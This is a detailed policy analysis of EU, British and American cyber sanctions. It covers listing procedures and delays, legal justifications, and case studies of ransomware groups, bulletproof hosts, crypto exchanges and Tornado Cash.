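When a customer's name matches one on a sanctions list, a bank checks details such as a date of birth to rule out people who only share the name. British firms used to have two official lists, but OFSI closed its own on 28 January 2026. *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* (2024) now directs firms to the UK Sanctions List alone.

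Under American sanctions, an American company may not supply money, goods or services to a listed party or receive them from one. It could not use servers that a listed company offered, even for free. The EU's ban is narrower and covers only what the listed party receives.

These bans also apply to victims. *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* explains that the British ban covers cryptocurrency, so a hospital that paid a ransom to a listed gang to recover its files could break the law.

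EU law also protects businesses when a listing forces them to break a contract. A listed hosting company, for example, cannot win compensation from a European customer that stopped paying because of the freeze.

Britain's cyber regulations provide for director disqualification, which stops a listed person from running a British company, according to the government's *Cyber sanctions: statutory guidance* (2026). The other two sets of cyber rules have no such penalty.

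The EU's travel ban has several exceptions. A member state does not have to turn away its own citizens, and it may admit a listed person for urgent humanitarian reasons, certain intergovernmental meetings or court proceedings. Germany could therefore admit a listed hacker to stand trial.

### Companies owned by listed parties

*Starter guide to UK sanctions* explains that a British freeze also covers assets held by a third party that the listed person owns or controls. Otherwise, a listed person could easily avoid the freeze by keeping money in a company. The company itself may not be on any list, so a bank has to find out who owns or controls it.

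OFAC's 50 percent rule requires Americans to treat a company as listed if listed parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. The rule covers ownership but not control. If a listed hacker runs a company but owns only 10% of it, the company's assets are not frozen unless OFAC lists it separately.

Britain sets the ownership threshold at more than half, but it also looks at control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or to get the company to do what the listed person wants. Another difference is how it treats listed minority owners whose stakes add up to more than 50%. According to *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs*, OFSI would not normally combine their stakes unless, for example, they had agreed to act jointly.

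Suppose three listed Russians each own 20% of a software company and have no agreement with one another. An American bank must block the company's money, while a British bank might be free to keep serving it. A bank with branches in both countries would probably drop the customer.

The EU also freezes property that a listed party controls but does not own. This matters for hackers, who often put accounts and servers in the names of relatives or front companies. A freeze reaches these assets only if someone discovers the hacker's connection to them.

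### Penalties and licences

In the United States, a company can face a civil penalty even if it did not know it was dealing with a listed party (strict liability). The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed amount at $250,000 in 2007, and it has risen with inflation since. OFAC can reduce the penalty for a company that had good controls or reported itself. Wilful violations are crimes, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

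Britain adopted strict liability for civil penalties in June 2022. At the end of 2025 the maximum penalty was £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever was greater. A criminal conviction still requires proof that the person knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, what they were doing. Unlike Britain's civil rules, EU law protects businesses that did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking the rules. It lets member states set the penalties.

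Strict liability gives companies a strong reason to investigate their customers and to drop any who look risky. Dropping customers may help a government isolate a criminal hosting company, but it also hurts people who share a surname with a listed person or live in a country that companies consider risky.

A licence is official permission to do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. EU governments can use one to release frozen money for food, rent, medicine, taxes and legal fees, and the Council of the EU reminded everyone on the cyber list of this in May 2026. They can also allow payments to satisfy certain court judgments, which might help a victim who had won damages from a hacker. Interest can go into a frozen account, but it becomes frozen too.

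As written, the American order is stricter. It prohibits even humanitarian donations, such as food and medicine, to listed parties unless a licence or regulation allows them.

Governments sometimes issue licences to fix side effects of a listing that they did not foresee. In December 2016 the United States listed Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), an intelligence agency that also regulates encryption in Russia. American technology companies needed FSB paperwork to sell ordinary phones and laptops there. In February 2017 OFAC issued a general licence that let any company get this paperwork, and pay limited fees for it, without applying to OFAC first.

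### Getting off the list

EU listings expire unless the Council renews them. In May 2026 it renewed all the cyber listings until 18 May 2027 and, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions*, updated its reasons for listing four people and one organisation. Eight countries outside the EU, including Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina, said they would follow the renewed measures. The legal framework itself runs until 18 May 2028, according to CADE's *EU prolongs sanctions for cyberattackers until 2026*.

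American presidents renew the national emergency behind the cyber order every year, most recently in March 2026, but individual listings have no expiry date. A listed party can ask OFAC to remove it from the list, arguing that the listing was a mistake or that circumstances have changed. In Britain a listed party first asks the minister to cancel the listing and can then go to the High Court.

People who give up hacking can still stay on the sanctions list, because the British regulations cover anyone who "is or has been" involved and the American order covers those who "have engaged in" an attack. Hackers who expect to stay listed anyway have less reason to stop, so sanctions are less effective at coercing them. A government that wanted to change a hacker's behaviour could state in advance what would earn removal, but none of the three laws requires it to.

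### Whether international law allows cyber sanctions

Russia, China and many developing countries object to sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved. Western governments generally answer that they have the right to decide who enters their countries and whose money passes through their banks.

The Western position is supported by *Lotus*, a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice under which states are free to act unless a rule of international law forbids it. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* (2023), an article in the *Israel Law Review*, applies this principle to economic relations, which states may conduct as they like if they respect their treaties and customary law. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act a retorsion. Refusing a visa to a Russian hacker is a clear example, and freezing the hacker's bank account usually looks like one too.

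The sanctioning government needs a further justification if the freeze breaks a legal obligation. It might have promised in an investment treaty to protect the target's property, or made trade commitments at the World Trade Organization. A foreign state's property can also have immunity, although lawyers disagree about whether this protects it only from courts or also from a government's freeze. This disagreement matters more when the target is a military unit than when it is a criminal.

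Some treaties have an exception for security measures. If a treaty has no such exception, the government may have to rely on the law of countermeasures, which lets a state break an obligation in response to another state's unlawful act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The target state must have broken international law. The response must be proportionate and aim to make that state stop or repair the harm, and it should end once the state complies. The injured state normally has to ask for compliance first.

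The treaties matter because a sanction can break one without violating the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that American economic pressure on Nicaragua, including a trade embargo, did not violate that rule, but that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries.

Cyber sanctions are often hard to justify legally as countermeasures. Many respond to an attack that ended years earlier, and some target criminals with no proven link to a government. The EU's cyber listings also don't accuse a state, so to defend an asset freeze as a countermeasure against Russia, the EU would have to accuse Russia separately and show that Russia was responsible.

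Another dispute is whether a state may impose sanctions over an attack on another state. The 2001 rules clearly allow the injured state to take countermeasures but leave open whether other states may do so too. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* quotes the legal scholar Marco Gestri, who called the EU "a trailblazer" in such collective countermeasures. If an EU asset freeze over an attack on Ukraine broke a treaty with Russia, the EU might need this doctrine to justify it.

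The UN Charter gives the Security Council the power to impose sanctions, and critics of unilateral sanctions argue more broadly that powerful countries should not bypass it to coerce weaker ones. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly condemned unilateral coercive measures, mainly with the votes of developing countries and over Western opposition. When UN talks on cybersecurity failed to reach agreement in June 2017, Cuba complained that the draft text would have legitimised sanctions by states claiming to be victims of cyberattacks.

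Defenders reply that the Charter gives the Security Council this power without taking away each state's freedom to limit its own economic relations. The General Assembly's resolutions are not binding. Russia and China could veto any Security Council sanctions against themselves, which explains why governments act alone but does not establish that they may legally do so.

The critics' case looks weak against an ordinary listing, in which one hacker loses a visa and access to a bank account. The critics would have to identify a rule that the listing breaks, and the *Nicaragua* judgment makes the general rule against intervention hard to use. Their case is stronger when a freeze reaches state property or when a government pressures companies in other countries to obey its sanctions.

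Governments also disagree about countries that shelter hackers without directing them. France and the Netherlands say countries have a legal duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. Government experts described this as a voluntary norm in a 2015 UN report. If France and the Netherlands are right, a country that ignores a ransomware gang may be breaking international law, and the countries harmed could take countermeasures against it without proving that it controlled the gang.

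## Who decides, how long it takes and what stops a listing

Good evidence and clear legal authority don't guarantee a listing, because someone still has to decide to make it. In the EU, all 27 member governments must agree. In Britain one ministry decides, and in the United States the Treasury decides, though the White House can stop a listing.

### The three procedures

An EU listing begins with a proposal from a member government or from the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. The Council must approve it unanimously, so a government that knows who attacked it must persuade 26 others, some of which can't check the evidence themselves. Many members are reluctant to share sensitive intelligence even with each other, according to Lausberg. Proposals therefore rely heavily on public sources, which are often less detailed. That makes a listing harder to defend in court and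 hesitant governments harder to convince.

The last steps can be quick. A draft of the July 2026 listings, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2026), is dated 7 July, and the Council adopted almost identical wording six days later. Most of the work must have come before the draft, since the governments had evidently settled the names and reasons by then.

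The yearly renewal of the listings needs unanimity too, which gives every government a regular chance to object to names it has already accepted.

In Britain, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office decides whom to sanction. It needs no other government's consent, and Parliament doesn't vote on individual names. Lausberg argues that this makes Britain faster and lets it time a listing to coincide with police action or a public accusation. Britain also gets intelligence from its Five Eyes allies, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but Lausberg warns that trust within the alliance has come under pressure during President Trump's second term.

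Some recent cases show the difference in speed. Britain and its allies listed the hosting company Media Land in November 2025, eight months before the EU did. When the EU listed 24 employees of a Moscow propaganda firm in November 2026, Britain had already listed 22 of them, according to Martin.

Under the American cyber order, the Treasury secretary consults the attorney general and the secretary of state before listing someone. Congress doesn't vote on the names. Few people have to agree, but all of them work for the president, whose other aims for the country concerned may conflict with a listing.

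### How long listings take

The table shows the time between each attack and the listing over it, from shortest to longest. Some delays are approximate because the attack lasted for months or the published reasons give only the year.

| Attack | Date of attack | Listed by | Date of listing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | US | 15 March 2018 | 261 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | US | 6 September 2018 | 482 days |
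| Attack on a Danish water utility | December 2024 | EU | 13 July 2026 | About 19 months |
| Attempted hack of the OPCW | April 2018 | EU | 30 July 2020 | About 27 months |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | EU | 30 July 2020 | 1,129 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | EU | 30 July 2020 | 1,175 days |
| Attacks on Estonia | 2020 | EU | 27 January 2025 | More than 4 years |
| Hack of the German parliament | Spring 2015 | EU | 22 October 2020 | About 5½ years |

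The American figure for NotPetya makes the US response look a little better than it was, because OFAC had already listed the GRU in December 2016 over election interference. The March 2018 listing added an accusation but probably had little further effect on the GRU's finances.

The EU's figures for the older attacks make the Council look slower than it was, because the EU had no cyber sanctions law until 17 May 2019, 735 days after WannaCry. The Council then took another 440 days to list anyone for that attack, slightly less than the 482 days the US took in total.

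The law was already in place when Estonia was attacked, but the EU still took more than four years to list three Russian officers for the attacks. Estonia didn't publicly accuse the officers until September 2024, less than five months before the EU listed them, so most of the delay came before the Council had a public Estonian accusation to vote on.

Public accusations can come even later. In July 2026, the EU accused Russia's 16th Centre of spying on the French government since 2010, Eunews (2026) reported. The Council did not add the 16th Centre to its cyber list that day.

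### Why delay weakens the message

Lausberg argues that long delays make sanctions less useful both as a deterrent and as a signal. For years, other hackers can see that someone carried out a serious attack and faced no visible consequences. By the time the officers are listed, they may have changed jobs and their group may have replaced its servers. If Washington or London has already named the same people, the EU listing also adds little new information, though it extends the freeze to European banks.

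A government may still have good reasons to wait. Investigators might be watching the hackers, and a wrong accusation would do more damage than a late one. Delay also matters less when the target is still active. The EU listed the hacktivist group NoName057(16) in November 2026, more than four years after it emerged in March 2022, but researchers had recently linked the group to a campaign that published European officials' personal details. The listing could still make it riskier to help the group.

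Governments can accuse an attacker without waiting to list it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* that the EU and Britain both blamed the 16th Centre in July for an attack on Poland's energy grid about seven months earlier, in December. The attack failed, but British officials said it could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

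### Counting the listings

The EU has added names to its cyber list seven times.

| Date | Main targets | People added | Organisations added | Total on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2020 | Those blamed for WannaCry, NotPetya, Cloud Hopper and the OPCW attempt | 6 | 3 | 6 people, 3 organisations |
| 22 October 2020 | Those blamed for the hack of the German parliament | 2 | 1 | 8 people, 4 organisations |
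| 24 June 2024 | Members of the hacking groups Callisto, Armageddon and Wizard Spider | 6 | 0 | 14 people, 4 organisations |
| 27 January 2025 | GRU officers blamed for the attacks on Estonia | 3 | 0 | 17 people, 4 organisations |
| 16 March 2026 | Chinese and Iranian companies | 2 | 3 | 19 people, 7 organisations |
| 13 July 2026 | Russian officers, criminals, hacktivists and companies | 8 | 4 | 27 people, 11 organisations |
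| 16 November 2026 | NoName057(16) | 0 | 1 | 27 people, 12 organisations |

The total stood at 17 people and four organisations for more than a year, until March 2026. That month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities*, the Council listed the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group, whose products hackers allegedly used to break into more than 65,000 devices in 2022 and 2023. It also listed the Chinese company Anxun, Anxun's two founders and the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad.

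The July package was the EU's largest. The Council of the EU announced sanctions on nine people and four organisations, but its *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) adds only eight people to the cyber list. The ninth presumably went onto a separate EU list for people involved in Russian attempts to destabilise Europe.

Two of the eight are officers of GRU unit 29155, which the EU had blamed for the attacks on Estonia. Two others hacked for the group Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. The Council accuses another two of developing and selling LummaC2, malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. The last two are a senior figure behind the Trickbot and Conti malware and the owner of Media Land.

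The organisations include Media Land, its sister company and Z-Pentest, the group the Council blames for the attack on the Danish water utility. The fourth is Impuls, a company owned by one of the GRU officers and registered at a flat in Rostov-on-Don. According to the Council, Impuls supplied servers and handled payments for the unit's hacking, letting the GRU work through a firm with no formal link to the Russian state.

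Banks will find some of these people easier to identify than others. The entry for Media Land's owner has a date of birth and a passport number. The entries for the two men accused over LummaC2 have neither and describe the men as "allegedly Russian". A bank with a customer called Maksim Voronin would have little besides the name to help it tell whether he is the man listed.

Britain listed 24 names the same day. Lausberg had written in March that simultaneous EU and British listings were "often unrealistic", because the EU needs more time to assemble evidence and get agreement. The July package showed that the EU and Britain could list on the same day, at least when they prepared well ahead, though they still used separate laws and chose their own targets.

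The Council identified the unit 29155 men as GRU members, but its reasons for listing the LummaC2 sellers don't accuse them of working for Russia. Stan's claim that Europe had decided to abandon the distinction between Russian state hackers and criminals therefore overstates the change.

In November the Council listed 30 people and two organisations, but it put only NoName057(16) on the cyber list. The rest went onto the Russia list, including the Moscow propaganda firm Social Design Agency and its employees. EconoTimes' *EU Sanctions Moscow Political Technology Firm and Pro-Russian Hacker Group* (2026) puts the cyber total after this round at 27 people and 12 organisations, which matches the sum of the seven packages. The EU added 18 of those 39 names in 2026.

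These figures leave out some hackers. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on members of unit 29155 and the hacking group Cadet Blizzard for attacks on governments. The cyber list didn't grow that month, so they must have gone onto the Russia list. That list covered 111 people and 21 organisations by November 2026, though many of them are propagandists. It also gives the EU more options. Martin explains that the EU can use it to ban deals involving servers and network equipment.

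In March 2026 Britain had roughly 82 people and 13 organisations on its cyber list, more than four times the EU's total before its March package and between three and four times its total afterwards. If Britain put all 24 of its July names on that list and removed nobody, its total would now be close to 120, about three times the EU's 39.

A longer list doesn't necessarily do more harm to attackers, because a government can list a military unit once or list 20 of its officers separately. But the gap suggests that Britain finds it much easier to list people, since both governments face many of the same hackers.

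### How a trade deal stopped an American listing

Salt Typhoon is a long-running espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China broke into telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere, as well as the network of one American state's Army National Guard. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, OFAC listed a Chinese company over the campaign.

American officials later planned to list China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that the Trump administration had halted the plan because it did not want to endanger a trade truce with China, and that it would also hold back major new export controls.

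The two countries had agreed the truce on 30 October. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) reports that Washington promised not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, and Beijing promised to hold off on requiring export licences for crucial rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. As part of the deal, Washington also delayed by a year a rule that would have extended its trade restrictions on some Chinese companies to many of their affiliates, according to Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025). OFAC has a separate rule with a similar name for companies owned by listed parties.

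The public evidence for why the listing stopped is a press report about private decisions. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reported that the Treasury declined to comment on it. But later events fit the report. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the two presidents met in May 2026, found that the administration had still not responded in proportion to the intrusions, which may have exposed nearly every American's phone data.

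The administration may have made a sensible trade. A Chinese intelligence ministry probably keeps little money in American banks, so the listing would have been mainly a signal, while a shortage of rare earths could have hurt American factories. But the trade also gave Chinese officials reason to think that control over a vital export can protect their spies from sanctions. Washington made the threats in 2015, but ten years later China had enough leverage to make it hold back, and the reported terms of the truce included no promise about hacking.

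The American procedure is fast because one administration makes the decision, but that also makes a listing easy to give up in a bargain. A British foreign secretary could make a similar bargain. In the EU, 27 governments unanimously listed two Chinese companies in March 2026, about three months after Washington reportedly dropped its plan to list a government ministry. Listing companies is a smaller step, but the EU's decision shows that requiring unanimity doesn't always produce the weakest response.

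### Whether the EU should drop unanimity

Lausberg recommends letting the Council adopt cyber sanctions by qualified majority. A proposal from the High Representative would then normally need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. One government could no longer force the others to remove a name or weaken the stated reasons. Lausberg thinks listings would become quicker, more numerous and more detailed.

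The EU treaty allows majority votes on some decisions that carry out an existing foreign policy decision, and adding a name to a sanctions list could arguably qualify. However, the 2019 cyber sanctions decision requires unanimity for listings. Changing that rule would also require unanimity, so governments that value their veto would have to agree to give it up. Even if they did, the treaty lets a government block a majority vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy".

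Defenders of unanimity have some good arguments. An outvoted government would have to freeze assets, and perhaps face retaliation from Russia or China, over an accusation it did not accept. It might enforce the sanctions half-heartedly, which matters because national authorities grant the licences and punish violations. An accusation backed by all 27 governments also carries more diplomatic weight than one that several opposed.

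Unanimity may also improve the evidence, because a sceptical government can insist on seeing more before it agrees. EU judges may later ask for the same material. If a proposal needed only 15 votes, the government holding the intelligence could share it with fewer people, leaving the Council with weaker evidence. Lausberg counters that compromise among 27 governments already makes listings less clear and less detailed.

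Majority voting would probably save less time than its supporters hope. The Estonian case took more than four years, and majority voting could have saved at most a few months of that, after the public accusation. It might make a bigger difference to cases that never reach a vote, because governments may not propose a name they expect another government to veto. Council negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

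Lausberg also suggests that smaller groups of willing governments act together, with Britain if possible, when the Council is stuck. This would work well for public accusations, which any government can already make, but less well for asset freezes. If five EU countries froze a hacker's money, the hacker could still use a bank in any of the other 22.

Better intelligence sharing would deal with more of the delay, and the EU could improve sharing without changing how the Council votes. Lausberg proposes strengthening the EU's own intelligence centre and giving more forensic help to members with fewer specialists. In the meantime, governments could publish an accusation early, with technical details that help companies block the attackers, and add the listing once they have the evidence and votes.

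## Listing criminals, hosting companies, money services and software

Criminals are more exposed to sanctions than military hackers, who draw a state salary and may never need anything from a Western business. A ransomware gang gets its money from its victims, many of them American or European companies that have to obey sanctions law. It may also depend on enablers, which are businesses such as hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges that serve attackers but don't carry out attacks themselves. Enablers have to find customers, take payments and buy services from other firms, which may refuse to deal with them once they are listed.

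A listing can therefore hurt criminals even if they have no money in a Western bank. But they can often get round it by changing their name or setting up a new company.

### Ransomware groups

In many ransomware groups, an operator writes the malware and runs the website where victims negotiate. Other criminals, called affiliates, use both to carry out attacks, and the operator takes a share of each ransom, perhaps 20%. If either the operator or the affiliate is on a sanctions list, a victim who pays could be breaking the law.

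**Evil Corp**, a Russian group, was an early test of sanctions on cybercriminals. In December 2019 OFAC listed the group and its leader, Maksim Yakubets, over malware they had used to steal more than $100 million, mostly by capturing bank logins. The group had also moved into ransomware. Firms that negotiate and pay ransoms for victims became wary of any attack that looked like Evil Corp's work, so the group kept renaming its ransomware. Security researchers linked the group to WastedLocker in 2020 and then to Hades, Phoenix CryptoLocker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. PayloadBIN used another gang's name, apparently so that victims would think they were paying that gang.

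In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that hackers linked to Evil Corp had started using LockBit, a ransomware service with so many affiliates that victims would struggle to tell who had attacked them. In October 2024 Britain listed 16 people linked to Evil Corp, including a LockBit affiliate, according to Information Security Buzz's *More Evil Corp Actors Exposed, Including LockBit Affiliate* (2024).

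Evil Corp stayed in business after the 2019 listing, but the listing forced it to give up its own brand and share its ransoms with LockBit's operator. It is unclear whether the group earned much less as a result.

RUSI discussed the case at an online workshop in February 2025. The 35 participants came from Britain, the United States and Canada, and included ransom brokers, cryptocurrency tracers, lawyers and government officials. According to *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, by MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin, the participants broadly agreed that sanctions had reduced criminals' trust in ransomware services and made it harder for some listed people to get paid.

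Participants also said that the checks on ransom payments are unreliable. Before paying, a broker compares the attackers' cryptocurrency addresses, chat accounts, code and phrasing with what is known about listed people. One participant compared the decision to "rolling the dice". Another refused to make a payment because part of it seemed likely to reach a listed party, but the victim found a different firm that would pay.

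At the time of the workshop, no regulator had fined anyone for paying a ransom in breach of sanctions. Participants said fear of a fine still made victims think before paying, although MacColl and colleagues note that careful brokers were probably more likely to attend. Britain and the United States could make the rule clearer by listing whole ransomware brands instead of individual criminals. They haven't done so, partly because it would leave some victims with no legal way to buy back their files.

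**LockBit** faced both a police operation and sanctions. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other police forces took over the group's servers and website. On 7 May the United States, Britain and Australia listed Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian they identified as LockBit's administrator. Khoroshev took a share of the ransoms, so paying any LockBit affiliate became a legal risk. Affiliates also had reason to doubt that Khoroshev could protect their identities.

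One workshop participant cited an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that payments to LockBit fell 79% in the second half of 2024. The police operation probably explains much of that drop. On the day Khoroshev was named, the NCA said the number of active affiliates had already fallen from 194 to 69 since February. But a year after the takedown, FDD wrote that LockBit had persisted, probably because it could rebuild its infrastructure.

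### Whether victims are paying less

The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, counts ransomware payments using reports from banks and other financial firms. According to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), payments rose from about $620 million in 2022 to a record $1.1 billion in 2023, then fell to $734 million in 2024. These totals include some attempted payments and exclude unreported payments.

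Chainalysis looks for ransom payments on public blockchains, the shared records of cryptocurrency transactions. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, it counts $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. The apparent 8% fall may disappear as the company finds more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million.

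More recent evidence comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks. According to its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Among victims who paid, the median payment was $400,000.

Sanctions may have contributed to the fall since 2023, but there are several other likely causes:

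- **Police operations.** FinCEN links the 2024 fall to the LockBit takedown and to the FBI's disruption of another large group, ALPHV/BlackCat, in December 2023.
- **Better preparation.** More companies have backups and can restore their files without the attackers' help.
- **A weaker threat.** Many gangs now steal data without locking it, then charge for a promise to delete it. Victims can't check whether the gang keeps that promise.

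The timing is also weak evidence that sanctions work. Britain and the United States jointly listed seven members of the Conti and Trickbot ransomware group in February 2023, and ransom payments reached their record that year.

*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues, usefully separates the effect on one group from the effect on ransomware as a whole. LockBit lost most of its income, but its affiliates could join other groups or work alone. In Coveware's latest figures, no group has more than 6% of cases. Some workshop participants thought sanctions had helped break up the big groups, and warned that this could be worse for victims. Small, unknown gangs are less likely to supply a working decryption key and more willing to use aggressive tactics.

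Ransom payments are also a poor measure of harm. Gangs claimed 50% more victims on their websites in 2025 than the year before, although some padded their lists with old victims or those of other gangs. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, more than twice the ransoms Chainalysis has so far counted worldwide for that year.

### Hosting companies that ignore complaints

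Ransomware gangs need servers. "Bulletproof" hosting companies rent servers and internet addresses to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and the police. These companies are vulnerable too, because they need space in data centres and larger networks to carry their traffic.

The United States and Britain listed **Zservers**, a Russian host that LockBit used, on 11 February 2025, and Australia followed the next day. Willkie (2025) notes that Britain also listed six employees and the company's British front, XHost, which made it harder to carry on under the XHost name. The listings could cut Zservers off from banks and suppliers, but removing its servers took a police raid. On 12 February Dutch police raided an Amsterdam data centre and, as The Record's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* reports, seized the machines Zservers was using there.

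**Aeza**, another Russian host, had time to adapt. Researchers could follow what it did because the records showing who holds internet addresses are public. The main events in 2025 were:

- **1 July:** OFAC listed Aeza Group, two affiliated companies and four people.
- **Within 24 hours:** Aeza began moving its American internet addresses to a Serbian company, which someone had registered only hours after the listing.
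- **4 July:** A block of addresses moved from the Serbian company to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain.
- **20 July:** The security company Silent Push detected more addresses moving to Hypercore, whose new network already had more than 2,100.
- **19 September:** Britain listed Aeza's main British company, Aeza International.
- **19 November:** The United States and Britain listed Hypercore. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they also listed Aeza's new director and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

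Aeza had begun moving its addresses within a day, while the governments took 141 days to list Hypercore. American companies might have had to block Hypercore anyway under OFAC's 50 percent rule, but an outsider would have struggled to find out who owned it.

Much of this timeline comes from *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, by the security company Recorded Future. Recorded Future also found that, months after the American listing, about half of Aeza International's address blocks still reached the internet through Aurologic, a German network company. Aurologic's chief executive said that Aeza Group was not a contractual customer and that Aurologic complied with German law.

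EU sanctions law may not have required Aurologic to stop serving Aeza, because Aeza isn't on the EU's cyber list. VSquare, an investigative news outlet, notes that Aeza can continue to operate in Europe without an EU listing. An EU listing would probably hurt Aeza more than another round of American sanctions, though it might find a carrier elsewhere. Aeza had turned to Aurologic in 2024 after a British supplier ended its contract.

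**Media Land** was in a similar position until the EU listed it in July 2026. The American, British and Australian listings of November 2025 had covered its owner and the people who handled its money. According to The Record, they included a financial manager and a man accused of collecting customers' payments. But for the next eight months, EU companies could still supply Media Land without breaking EU sanctions.

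Stark Industries, a hosting company, prepared for sanctions and still got caught. In May 2025 the EU listed the company and the two Moldovan brothers behind it under its sanctions over Russian destabilisation. News of the plan had leaked almost two weeks earlier, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the company's network moved to a Dutch firm, WorkTitans, before the listing. Recorded Future (2025) found that the hosting business publicly changed its name nine days after the listing. The leak gave the brothers the kind of warning that the General Court had said targets shouldn't get.

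A year later, Dutch financial crime investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men on suspicion of helping the brothers evade sanctions. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* adds that the servers had allegedly supported the hacktivist group NoName057(16). Sanctions hadn't kept the servers offline, but they had made it a crime to help the brothers, which gave investigators grounds to act.

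### Exchanges and other money services

Victims make almost all ransom payments in bitcoin, which accounted for 97% of the transactions reported to FinCEN. No company issues bitcoin, so nobody can cancel a criminal's coins. Governments can instead pressure the exchanges that convert bitcoin into ordinary money.

Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of something like the dollar, are easier to control because the companies that issue them can often freeze them. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, also by Chainalysis, says that the issuer Tether has frozen addresses linked to scams and sanctions evasion. The risk of freezing may be one reason ransomware gangs still prefer bitcoin.

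OFAC first listed the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022 for handling criminals' money, but the exchange stayed in business for almost three more years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million held there. Customers then moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which OFAC listed that August.

Grinex traded A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble. Tether cannot freeze A7A5, because a different company issues it. Fortune (2026) reports that A7A5 launched in February 2025 and handled about $93 billion in transactions in less than a year. RUSI cites a broader estimate that sanctioned entities received $104 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, almost eight times the previous year's figure. A7A5 probably explains much of that increase. Most of this activity was unrelated to ransomware, but A7A5's growth shows how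 quickly a country can build a payment system that depends less on Western companies.

Criminals can also use Chinese-language money laundering networks, which handled $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). These networks used almost 1,800 wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier, so listing a single wallet or launderer would have little effect on them.

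More encouragingly, participants in RUSI's workshop said that sanctions on exchanges and laundering services had made it harder for ransomware gangs to use their profits. A gang that loses a trusted exchange has to find another, which may charge more, steal its money or turn out to be under police control. These difficulties constrain criminals even if they don't stop ransomware.

### Tornado Cash

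Most cryptocurrency mixers that governments had acted against were businesses whose operators took customers' coins and sent back different ones. Tornado Cash instead works through programs stored on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run software as well as record payments.

A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. The user can later withdraw one ether to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit.

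The developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019. In 2020 they gave up their power to change or shut down its main pools, after more than 1,000 volunteers helped generate the secret numbers needed to set up the proofs securely. Since then the pools have run without an operator. The developers still maintained a website that made the pools easier to use, and holders of a digital token could vote on other parts of the project.

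OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 and added the pools' addresses to the sanctions list. It said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion figure was far too high. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that about $7 billion in total had been sent through Tornado Cash, and it could link around $1.5 billion of that to crime. Many of the other users may have wanted privacy, since anyone can look up the payments to and from an Ethereum address.

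Businesses reacted immediately. The code-sharing site GitHub took down the project's pages, and Circle, which issues a dollar stablecoin, froze the coins it could reach in the pools. But the pools kept working. Someone used them to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, who could not refuse the money and so had technically received funds from a listed party. OFAC later said it would not prioritise enforcement in such cases.

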